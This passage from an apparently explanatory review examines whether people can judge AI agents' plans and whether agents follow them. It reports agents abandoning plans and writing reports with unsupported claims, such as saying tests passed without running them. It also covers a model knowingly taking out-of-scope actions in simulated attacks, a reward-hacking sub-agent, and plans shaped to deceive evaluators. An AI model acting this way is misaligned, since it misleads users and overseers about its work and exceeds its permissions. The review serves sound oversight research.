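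Some decline was inevitable, because a plan that already scores 5 can only get worse. The sound plans fell to an average of about 4.5 in one group and 4.7 in the other. The flawed plans had more room to improve, but their average barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.63 in one group and 2.73 in the other. The currency plan improved, but the card and repair plans got slightly worse, even though the repair plan needed only its last step deleted and deletion was the most common edit (394 in all).

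Editing raised the success rate of the currency trades from zero to 10% in one group and 13% in the other, so some people found and fixed a flaw that almost nobody would notice without knowing the rule. But edits also broke plans that worked. The alarm task succeeded 95% and 89% of the time in the groups that couldn't edit, compared with 75% and 82% in the groups that could. Across all six tasks, the group that could edit but not intervene later had the lowest success rate, at 47%, and the group that could do both had the highest, at 56%, though the differences in overall success weren't statistically significant.

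People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand and frustration, and less confidence in the plan. One participant found the planning so challenging that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". He et al. had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging does, but it didn't improve the calibration of their trust.

### Plans that people like and plans that help

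People often judge better when they can compare two things than when they answer yes or no about one. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had people compare two plans for the same question. Their system, Planorama, has 300 multi-step questions in school mathematics and trivia, and four language models wrote the plans. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

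On each question, a person first saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The system then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time for up to three minutes, using a calculator or a web search. Because people carried out the plans themselves, with no agent involved, they were judging what would help them, not whether to let a machine proceed.

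To decide which plan was more helpful, Balepur and colleagues couldn't just compare success rates. Nobody could try both plans for a question, since they would know the answer by the second attempt, and one plan might happen to get more skilful users. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the people and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability of a correct answer is

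P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when someone uses that plan, and γ sets how sharply success depends on skill. If γ is 1 and a person's skill exceeds the difficulty by 1, they answer correctly 73% of the time. If the other plan lowers β by 1, the same person answers correctly 88% of the time. A related equation uses β to predict how long people take when they answer correctly. For any one question, the plan with the lower β is the more helpful of the two.

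The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of the mathematics pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs, with ties counted as half. With about 150 pairs of each kind, neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

Part of this may be measurement error, and people may have judged the plans better than the figures suggest. Each plan had only about seven users on average, so the method must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful. If the labels were right three times out of four and people picked the truly more helpful plan 60% of the time, their choices would match the labels only 55% of the time.

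Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the labels. The system assigned plans at random, so about half of the users who had expressed a preference got the plan they wanted. If people knew what would help them, this half should have done better, but there was hardly any difference in accuracy or speed in either subject. Balepur and colleagues conclude that individual taste doesn't explain the gap, since people also failed to pick what helped them personally. But the result would be much the same if the two plans in most pairs were about equally good, leaving little difference to detect.

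People are good at telling a clearly incorrect plan from a normal one when they see the two side by side. Balepur and colleagues included such pairs among their attention checks, and only seven people failed any of the checks. An evaluator who sees a single plan can't make that comparison.

### Why the less helpful plan won

Balepur and colleagues looked for features of the text that predicted which plan people chose. People preferred shorter plans with fewer steps. In trivia, they also liked plans that repeated words from the question. In mathematics, they favoured plans with a repetitive vocabulary, perhaps because lines that all begin with "calculate" look well organised.

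These features explained only 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences. They explained even less of the variation in helpfulness, about 5% in trivia and none in mathematics. The preference for shorter plans was sometimes justified, because shorter plans helped somewhat in trivia.

In 129 cases, most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one case, users had to find which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. The plan people preferred used a single search, which sent one user to a page about a tournament. The other plan split the question into two searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly. The shorter plan failed because of how the search engine responded, not because of an error in the plan, and nobody could have predicted that response by reading it.

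In another case, the two plans differed by a phrase. One told users to find the "major films" of the director Andrew Stanton, and the other told them to find his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second plan, perhaps because it sounded more exciting. Five people using it typed the phrase into the search engine and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a flop. Accuracy was 67% with the second plan and 100% with the first.

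People also chose a worse plan because it was familiar. In one problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, and people had to find how many three-pointers she averages per game. Most chose a plan that worked with totals for all 15 games and divided at the end, an order that schools often teach. Only 30% of those who used this plan answered correctly, compared with everyone who used a plan that divided by 15 first and so worked with smaller numbers.

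Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most failures came from carrying out a valid step badly. An unhelpful plan in Planorama therefore usually differs from a flawed plan in He and colleagues' experiment, since it may lead users into mistakes even when every step is correct. But both results depend on who carries out the plan. The currency plan would have worked for a human assistant, and the plan about Stanton for someone who ignored the first search result.

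Balepur and colleagues also had a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans, which comes closer to plan approval. The agent did better with the plan people preferred in 55% of the mathematics pairs and 49% of the trivia pairs. People had chosen plans for their own use, so this isn't a fair test of whether they could predict the agent's performance, but it does mean that a plan's appeal to them was a poor guide to how well the agent would do with it. Some reward models used to train language models also give higher scores to plans that appeal to people, so training can introduce the same problem.

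### Whether a better display helps

If people miss flaws because they can't see what a plan will lead to, a display that shows the consequences might help. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) tested one with a robot in *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*. In their system, Polaris, a user draws a chart of goals, such as "the cup is in the cupboard", and a planner works out the actions. The Plan Visualizer shows these actions on a map before the robot moves.

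Volunteers at a US naval laboratory were asked to program the robot to help clear up after a dinner. The robot would bring dirty dishes to the participant, wait while the participant washed them, and put them away. It could stop partway through if, for example, the participant forgot to tell it to wait until the dishes were on the drying rack. In the final sample, 17 people had access to the Plan Visualizer and 15 did not.

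People with the display wrote programs that would have left less work for a human to finish than the programs of people without it (p = 0.017). The two groups did not differ significantly on any other measure, including how many of the four objectives the robot met and how well it matched people's expectations. Porfirio and colleagues ran one-sided tests on a dozen measures, so a single significant result is weak evidence. Eight of the 17 people with the display wrote a correct or nearly correct program, as did six of the 15 without it.

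How people used the display is more informative. Eight people appeared to use it as intended, to check their work or find errors, and their programs could meet 3.6 of the four objectives on average. Four hardly used it or never opened it, and averaged 0.75. Two relied on it heavily but couldn't fix the problems they saw, and averaged 0.5. The display may have helped the first eight, but people who are good at programming robots may also be more likely to check their work. Across the whole sample, people more familiar with robots tended to write better programs.

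The participants were looking for mistakes in their own programs, so they already knew what they had meant the robot to do. An evaluator reading an agent's plan has to work out what the agent means to do.

Another series of studies tested a display that answers questions. The pilot, *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020), had only six participants, all planning researchers. The full version, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), used three planning problems, with 100 people for each: a parent's afternoon of errands, package delivery with limited fuel, and a Mars rover's day of work. Each goal was worth points, and no plan could achieve every goal.

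Participants chose which goals to insist on, and a planner looked for a plan that met them. Half of the participants could then ask why a plan left out a goal. The answer was a conflict, for example that shopping before sport would make it impossible to take a child to the music school. The program had computed all the minimal conflicts in advance. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The afternoon task had 25 minimal conflicts, the delivery task 37 and the rover task 102.

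People who could ask questions earned significantly more points throughout the afternoon problem, and from 15 minutes onwards in the delivery problem. They did not score significantly higher or lower in the rover problem, which had the most conflicts to keep track of. Yet people rated the explanations about equally helpful in all three problems, at about 6 out of 7.

The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the explanations. Eifler and colleagues dropped anyone who could ask questions but never did, which was a quarter of first-time users, but could not drop similarly passive people from the other group. Huber and colleagues' Pacman experiment had the same one-sided exclusion.

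In *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (2026), Schmalz, Groß and colleagues tried to improve the display by replacing the written list of conflicts with a chart of which goals clashed most often. They compared groups of 30 people and found that the chart made no significant difference to performance in any of the three problems. They also tested a version that relied on the conflicts alone and no longer computed example plans. Performance was significantly worse with this version in one problem, but the paper is inconsistent about which, naming the deliveries in one place and the parent's afternoon in another.

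Explanations seem to have helped when they told people something they couldn't easily work out, such as which goals exclude each other. The chart presented the same conflicts in a different form, and it didn't help. This pattern fits He and colleagues' suggestion of showing the predicted action next to each step, because a reader of the currency plan couldn't easily work out the predicted action. However, none of the display studies asked people to approve or reject an agent's plan, so they support the suggestion only indirectly.

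### From missed errors to missed intentions

People who miss errors in a plan may still notice signs of a bad intention, depending on why they missed the errors. If the people in He and colleagues' experiment skimmed the plans and trusted whatever looked orderly, they would probably also skim past a step that served an unwanted goal. If they read carefully but didn't know the rule of one action per main step, their failure is only weak evidence of how well they judge intentions, since people can object to a plan that sends the user's savings to a stranger without understanding the program.

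Some unwanted intentions should be easier to spot than these errors, because people are used to watching for theft and deceit but not for mistakes in main steps and substeps. The link between perceived risk and distrust supports this, since it suggests that people object when something about a task seems risky. But this would help only when the risk shows in the plan. A storage agent that intends to delete other teams' files can write "archive the old ones", which sounds no more dangerous than changing an alarm.

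Unwanted goals should be harder to spot than errors. A reader can find errors by comparing the plan with the request and looking for anything missing, contradictory or unnecessary. An unwanted goal may not create any such mismatch, so even an evaluator who caught every error would approve the commission-seeking agent from the Lisbon example.

The last line of the repair plan, which added something the assistant couldn't do, is the closest thing to a suspicious step in He and colleagues' materials. An unwanted intention could appear in a plan as an extra step, and only 10% of the people who couldn't edit or intervene distrusted this one. But it looked like a courtesy to the user, so we can't infer from their trust how they would react to an extra step that benefited someone else.

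Adding two kinds of plan to the experiment's six tasks could separate these explanations. One would contain an error that people could spot without knowing the program, such as a flight to the wrong city. The other would do everything the user asked, but make the currency trades through a dealer that pays the agent's developer. If people missed the wrong city, they weren't reading the plans. If they caught it but approved the dealer, they would be checking whether the plan worked and overlooking whose interests it served.

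## Does the agent do what its plan says?

An evaluator might read the plans well enough to catch both the wrong city and the paid dealer, but the agent could still use a dealer that its plan never mentioned. Approving a plan prevents harm only to the extent that the agent follows it. The plan–execution gap is the difference between the steps in a plan and the steps the agent takes.

A simple model shows roughly how much an evaluator's discrimination falls when an agent doesn't always follow its plan. Suppose the agent follows its plan in a share g of runs, and in the other runs its actions are unrelated to the plan but harmful just as often. If an evaluator distinguishes good plans from bad ones with discrimination d, their discrimination between good and bad executions is g × d. Carla, whose discrimination was 0.89 in the invented example, would fall to 0.22 with an agent that follows a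 quarter of its plans. Real agents that depart from a plan usually keep part of it, so the loss should be smaller, but evaluators can't recover it by reading plans better.

### Sub-agents with their own rewards

Designers of a hierarchical agent may train a sub-agent by reinforcement learning, using a reward that is supposed to represent completing its subgoal. Evaluators see the subgoal in the plan but not the reward, and the two can differ.

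Suppose the storage agent's designers give its archiving sub-agent 10 points once no old files are left on the disk, and deduct 0.01 points per action to encourage speed. Archiving 100 files properly means copying, checking and deleting each one, which takes 300 actions and earns 7 points. Deleting the files without copying them takes 100 actions and earns 9 points, so training will favour deletion. The sub-agent then reaches its subgoal as the reward defines it, but in a way nobody wanted, and the plan still reads "archive the old ones".

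A sub-agent can also pursue a different goal. If the old files in training were nearly always logs, it may have learned to delete logs, and it may keep deleting them on a server where the auditors need them. The second version of Director, whose worker also earns the task reward, has a similar risk.

The high-level policy may not correct any of this. If its reward depends on free space, a careless sub-agent makes its plans more successful, so the policy may learn to call that sub-agent more often. A person who doubts that the top-level agent shares their goals therefore has reason to ask whether each level below it does.

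In agents built on language models, a main agent often writes instructions for sub-agents, which may not have been trained separately for their subtasks. The more likely problem in these systems is lost context. If the approved plan begins with "leave files in use alone" but the main agent passes on only "archive the old ones", the sub-agent won't know to skip old files that are in use.

### How often agents keep to a written plan

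*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between declared plans and actions for three openly available language models: DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The models attempted tasks from four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). ALFWorld has household tasks in a text simulation, Mind2Web and WebArena have tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has bugs in real software for the agent to fix.

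In the main test, the model wrote a plan and then worked in a ReAct loop, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. The plan stayed in the text the model was reading, but the program did not force the model to follow it.

A rule-based program then compared each plan with the actions. It discarded any text that didn't describe an action, and matched the remaining steps to actions by their type and target. A run passed only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order, although it could take other actions in between. In one example, the plan was to fetch a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, which the rules allow.

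The table gives the share of runs that passed, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
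| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Oota and colleagues summarise the first three benchmarks as 22–45%, which omits Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench Verified. In their text, they attribute the 66–69% pass rate on WebArena to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about the same as on the other benchmarks. If the table is right, plan length doesn't explain why agents kept to their WebArena plans more often.

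The pass rate falls steeply with plan length partly because of the all-or-nothing rule. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step would pass with 51% of its three-step plans, 33% of its five-step plans and 13% of its nine-step plans, and several of the measured rates are close to these. A failed run may therefore include most of its plan, as in one printed example where the agent skipped two steps and carried on with later ones. Longer plans probably also belong to harder tasks, and some agents may have run out of actions, since every run was limited to 24. But even one skipped step can matter if it is a safeguard without which the evaluator would have objected to the plan.

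The check is rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed with each other on 71% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each of them. The program agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other, but all three values are low. The exact percentages therefore deserve little confidence, though poor matching alone would not easily explain the contrast between short and long plans. All three models are also weaker than the leading ones of 2026, which may keep to their plans more often.

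### A plan can still steer the next action

Written plans can affect what agents do. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) applied the causal test to written plans by editing them. Each agent was at a point in a customer service or office task where it could usefully look up either of two records first. The researchers wrote pairs of plans that differed only in the phrase specifying which record to look up first.

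In the retail tasks, one model began with record A in 90.9% of cases when the plan put A first and in 0.3% of cases when the plan put B first. Across two models and three groups of tasks, switching which record the plan put first changed the share of agents that chose the favoured record by 60 to 99 percentage points.

The same retail model also began with A in 84.9% of cases when it had no plan. Someone who tested the plan's influence by deleting it would have found a difference of only six points and might have concluded that the agent hardly used the plan. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap. It also affects how to interpret the pass rates above, because an agent can match its plan by taking steps it would have taken anyway. Such a match is no evidence that the agent would obey a correction from the evaluator.

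Li and colleagues tested a single choice between two harmless lookups, with the plan in view and only a few actions left. That is a much easier test than carrying out ten steps in order. When they let agents finish whole tasks, having a plan changed the success rate by −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points compared with having none, and the differences in the customer service tasks were all small enough to be due to chance. A plan can therefore strongly control the next action without reliably determining how the task ends.

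### Executors that enforce the plan

A developer can narrow the gap by building a program that takes the plan apart and controls the order in which the agent works on it. Oota and colleagues built four such executors:

- The predefined executor follows a complete plan without changing it.
- The sequential executor carries out one step at a time and revises the rest of the plan when necessary.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and sends each one to a worker.
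- The search executor tries several plans from the same starting point, and a language model picks the best result.

These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4, with the two unenforced conditions first:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 56% | 63% | 84% | 92% |
| Mind2Web | 6% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
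| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 37% | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 37% | 39% | 54% | 58% |

The rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld reflects both enforcement of the plan and extra attempts, since the search executor ran between three and four plans per task. To test the effect of the extra attempts, Oota and colleagues gave agents without a plan three attempts and the same judge. Search was still 12 to 38 points ahead on ALFWorld across the three models, so extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. The 92% figure also depends on every task going to the best executor. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the executor for each task itself, it succeeded on 72% of tasks.

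Search is nevertheless a poor model for plan approval because it resets the environment before each attempt. That works in a simulated kitchen but not on a file server whose files have been deleted. The agent also carries out every candidate plan, so an evaluator would have to approve all of them.

The predefined executor comes closest to what an evaluator might think they are approving, because the agent gets one plan and can't change it. It also brought the smallest benefit: compared with giving DeepSeek-V4 the plan as text, it raised success by 8 points on ALFWorld and by about 1 point on two other benchmarks, and lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. Developers who want an agent to succeed therefore have a reason to let it revise its plan, but each revision moves it away from the plan the evaluator approved. The hierarchical executor is a better compromise, because it raised success on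 ALFWorld to 84% in a single attempt and the program took its subgoals directly from the plan.

Enforcing a plan guarantees the order of its steps but not that the agent will complete them. On ALFWorld, the predefined executor completed the whole plan in 54% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, and the hierarchical one in 30% to 41%. DeepSeek-V4 completed only 37% of its hierarchical plans but succeeded in 84% of the tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, it succeeded without finishing the plan in at least 47% of tasks, which means many of the planned steps were unnecessary.

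Executors are also limited in what they can enforce. Oota and colleagues didn't run their matching program on these runs, because the executor's own log records which step it sent out and when. That log is good evidence that a worker received the instruction "archive the old ones", but it doesn't establish that the worker copied the files before deleting them. So even when an executor enforces the plan, the primitive actions a worker takes can still differ from the step it was given.

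Judging how good a plan looks doesn't replace checking its execution. Oota and colleagues had a language model score the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. The plans that DeepSeek-V4 received only as text scored 2.84, as high as those for any of its executors, although this condition had the lowest success rate of the five. For individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's score and success stayed between -0.18 and 0.18.

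### Divergence in real coding sessions

Benchmarks give agents artificial tasks with fixed limits. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) instead studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in total.

The researchers reduced plans and actions to six types: reading, writing, running a command, using the network, organising work (such as updating a task list), and everything else. They then measured how far each session diverged from its plan:

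divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the series of planned types, |P| is its length, and L is the log of types the agent carried out. LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest series that P and L share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the whole plan appears in the log in order and 1 if none of it does.

Suppose an agent says it will read a settings file, edit a function and run the tests, so P is read, write, run. It then reads two files and makes two edits but never runs the tests, so L is read, read, write, write. The longest shared series is read, write, which is two of the plan's three steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

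Divergence would also be 0.33 if the agent ran the tests first to see what was broken, then read the file and edited it. That order is arguably better than the planned one, whereas leaving out the tests is worse. If the agent read the wrong file, edited a function the user had asked it to leave alone and ran a command that deleted a folder, divergence would be 0, because the types of action match the plan. The measure is useful for large numbers of sessions, but a user can't rely on it to decide whether to worry about a single session.

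Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate divergence for the 2,646 sessions that had both a recognisable plan and a log. Divergence averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of planned steps. These results are less alarming than the ALFWorld results, mainly because the formula gives credit for a partly completed plan.

The average probably understates the gap. The typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions, and a log that long will almost always contain "read, write, run", whatever the agent had planned to read or write. The plans also included statements agents made after starting work, such as announcing the next edit, which a user could not have approved beforehand. When an agent both kept a task list and described its plans in prose, the two had little in common (an F1 score of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1). Combining them may have raised divergence in some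 sessions, for instance by counting the same intention twice. How far an agent departs from its plan therefore depends on which text the researcher or evaluator treats as the plan.

### What agents report afterwards

If an agent may depart from its plan, the user could compare the plan with the agent's final report. The coding sessions suggest that this comparison is unreliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, its average F1 score was 0.20.

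Few users would want to read about all 59 actions, but they can't tell what a shorter report leaves out. About 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A report that covers one action in eleven could easily omit one of these.

Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no command to do so.

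Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common such claims were, but their method failed validation. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported a claim when simple rules couldn't decide. They checked a sample of 99 of these claims by hand and accepted 36%, while the model had accepted 67%. The model and the human check agreed on 56% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.185. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. They suggest the true share is higher, since the model erred mostly in the agents' favour. For the same reason, reports may mention even fewer than one action in eleven. Their other check, on whether a model could extract planned steps from an agent's prose, passed with an F1 score of 0.81.

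They also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the execution. For each report, they calculated the share of its claims that appeared in order in the plan and subtracted the share that appeared in order in the log. Suppose the agent that never ran its tests reports that it edited the function and ran the tests. Both claims match the plan, but only the edit matches the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

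The median score was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the log. But scores rose as execution departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were closer to the log when agents had followed the plan exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan when agents had departed from it most. A user who checked the report against the approved plan would therefore be most likely to find a match when the agent had departed furthest from the plan, which is when a match is least informative about what the agent did.

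Part of this correlation follows from how the score is calculated. If the whole plan appears in the log in order, any part of the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the score can be positive only when the plan and log diverge. The correlation could therefore be positive even if agents never consulted their plans when writing reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, which hardly changed the result but doesn't remove this constraint. Recalculating the scores with reports swapped between sessions would help estimate how much of the drift is real. The researchers do not infer that the agents intended to mislead, and the unsupported claims about tests are a problem whether or not the drift is real.

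### Sound plans, poor execution

An agent can fail because its plan is bad or because it carries out a good plan badly. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated the two causes by giving agents sound plans. They used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest branch of a shop. Experts had marked the essential stages of each task, and the researchers turned these into plans of about three steps, which they corrected by hand.

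With these plans, the small model gpt-5-nano completed every step in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. The other two models tested did worse, at 29.2% and 17.3%. Nearly two thirds of gpt-5-nano's attempts failed even though the plan was good, so the failures must have come mostly from execution. It did even worse with plans it had written itself in ordinary prose, so planning errors added to the problem. Language models judged both completion and success. All three agents ran on cheap models that much stronger ones have overtaken, so the percentages are out of date as a measure of what web agents can do. The method still applies to any agent, because if the agent is given a good plan, whatever goes wrong afterwards is an execution error.

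Most of the errors were mundane. About 34% of gpt-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to visit directly did not work. It also repeated failed actions despite the feedback. An evaluator who approved one of these plans would have judged it correctly but still got a bad result.

About 17% of gpt-5-nano's actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use, an error that is harder to classify than the others. It often used a search engine when it was stuck, and sometimes found the information on another site. This is at worst a nuisance when an agent is looking up shop opening hours, but it would be serious if the agent had permission to read patient records in only one system.

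### Adaptation, incompetence and departures from scope

A measure of the plan–execution gap counts departures from the plan regardless of why they happened. Suppose the storage agent reaches "archive the old ones" and finds the archive full. It could compress the files where they are, which keeps them safe and frees some space. It could keep trying to copy them to the full archive until it runs out of time. Or it could use an administrator's password it found on the server to clear another team's archive. All three depart from the plan, but only the last gives the evaluator a reason to object to the agent's intentions.

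Many departures seem to be harmless adaptation. In the coding sessions, developers were no more likely to later change or remove an agent's code when the agent had diverged further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). But the measure of divergence is crude, and the result is reassuring only about the code, since a developer might not notice a deleted log or a copied password. Web agents also did better when they could change their plans. When Aghzal and colleagues let them write a new plan after a failed attempt, they succeeded considerably more often, even though the new plans had less in common with the experts' plans.

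Incompetence can look like adaptation at first. In one of Oota and colleagues' examples, an agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. It found no tomato in the fridge and took one from the countertop, as its plan allowed. It then spent most of its remaining actions opening, closing and examining the microwave, and the printed record ends before it reaches the garbage can. Nothing in this suggests an unwanted goal, and a more capable model would probably have finished the task.

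More capable agents can still exceed their authority. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its permitted scope and on telling users what work it had done, according to an AFP report in Thanh Niên, *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*.

The clearest sign that a departure from the plan isn't mere incompetence is that the agent recognised the limit before crossing it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw this in the earlier GPT-6 Astra during simulated cyber attacks. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute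 ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. OpenAI reports that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the institute found that it carried out unauthorised attacks more often. Both findings could be true, because the two sets of tests covered different situations.

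An agent can also exceed its scope without departing from its plan. "Archive the old ones" covers another team's files unless the plan excludes them, so a storage agent that archives them has a plan–execution gap of zero. To detect this, someone has to compare the agent's actions with a separate list of what it was permitted to do. Writing the limits into the agent's instructions may not be enough, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued its simulated attacks after the testers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Blocking the agent's access to other teams' folders on the server protects those files whether or not the agent follows its plan.

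## Can a plan be shaped to look right to the evaluator?

An agent can mislead an evaluator without stating anything false or departing from its plan, if a person or training process selected the plan for the impression it makes. The storage agent could carry out every step it lists, but its plan would be poor evidence of its goal if agents with unwanted goals had learned to write plans just like it.

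Shaping a plan for its reader can also be useful, depending on the purpose. A legible plan helps an observer infer an unknown goal. A predictable or explicable plan matches the expectations of an observer who already knows the goal. An approval-trained plan resembles plans that evaluators have rewarded. An evaluator might find all of these plans clear and sensible, but only a legible plan is shaped to distinguish one goal from another.

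### Revealing a goal and meeting expectations

The contrast between legible and predictable behaviour comes from research on how robots should move around people. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) define a movement as legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal can infer the movement. Legibility therefore depends on P(goal | movement) and predictability on P(movement | goal). Their models of both assume that people expect efficient movement.

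Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side. It can start in one of three ways, with these invented probabilities:

| Start of the movement | Goal: left cup | Goal: right cup |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Swing out to the left | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Swing out to the right | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The robot's goal is the cup on the right. An observer who knows this will expect it to start straight ahead, but that start leaves an observer who doesn't know at 50% for each cup. If the robot swings out to the right instead, the first observer sees a move they thought only 18% likely, while the second can be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 90% sure of the goal. The more predictable start is therefore less legible. Dragan and colleagues' experiments supported their prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict.

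*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes an algorithm that exaggerates a robot's motion, departing from the expected path to convey the robot's intent, with a limit on how surprising the path may become. In studies with novice users, legibility increased significantly within the limit, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

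A legible storage plan would include a step that a careful agent is much more likely to take than a careless one, such as checking with the files' owners, even when this was hardly necessary on that server. The evaluator would learn something from that step only if the agent was trying to be understood. An agent that can work out which behaviour best reveals its goal can also work out which best hides it, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same formalism to deception.

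### Plans that people can explain

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, apply a similar idea to whole plans. In one of their examples, a robot has to darken a room. The cheapest way may be to stand in front of the window, but people would expect it to adjust the blinds or switch off the lights. The planner therefore looks for a plan that minimises

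cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the person expects

where α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to meet expectations. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the expected plan directly. Zhang and colleagues assume that people make sense of a robot by assigning its actions to abstract tasks, so they estimate the distance from how easily people can do this.

1. People watch example plans one action at a time and label each action with the task it seems to serve. If they can't see what an action is for, they leave it without a label.
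2. A statistical model called a conditional random field learns to predict these labels from the action and the state of the world.
3. For a new plan, the model predicts the labels, and explicability is the share of actions that have one.
4. The planner uses this score to choose among finished plans or to guide its search for a plan.

Their rover example shows how the labels work. A rover must put a resource in a storage area and observe two places, and people can label its actions "collect", "store" or "observe". It drives to a resource and loads it, and people label both actions "collect". It then drives away from the storage area, which is unexpected, but people can still label this action because the rover is heading towards a place it has to observe. Next it drives back to where it was for no apparent reason, and that action gets no label. Three of the four actions have labels, so their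 explicability is 3/4.

(Zhang and colleagues also use the word "predictability", for how easily a person can guess the next task. They liken it to what Dragan and colleagues call legibility, so the same word has different meanings in the two papers.)

The short paper *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning* tested the method on a real robot that built towers from blocks. The blocks all looked alike, but some were heavy and took more effort to lift. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight towers, one made by taking explicability into account and the other by minimising effort alone. They could assign 97.3% of the actions to building the tower in the explicable plans, compared with 77.8% in the others. They also rated the explicable plans as more comprehensible, at 9.65 out of 10 against 6.92. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because the researchers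 chose problems where the plan that took the least effort was likely to look strange.

In the tower that the paper illustrates, the plan that took the least effort left a heavy block where it was and stacked two light ones on top. The explicable plan moved the heavy block, which took the robot more effort but made sense to people who couldn't see that the blocks differed in weight. Their ratings therefore depended on not knowing the weights, much as approval of the currency plan depended on not knowing that the assistant could take only one action per main step.

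Explicable planning can still prevent harm, because it changes what the robot does. In the short paper's version of the dark room, the optimal plan is to break the light bulbs, but a planner that favours what people expect would use the switch. The method assumes that the person knows the goal, usually because they set it. The labels record whether an action fits that goal, so a high score is not evidence that the agent has it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the score roughly indicates how likely the plan would be under the assumed goal, without comparing that goal to others.

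Both storage agents, for example, would score 3/3, because someone who assumes that the agent wants to free space safely could assign each of the three lines to that task. The score also doesn't account for detail. In the rover example, "collect" doesn't specify which resource, because that may not matter to the person.

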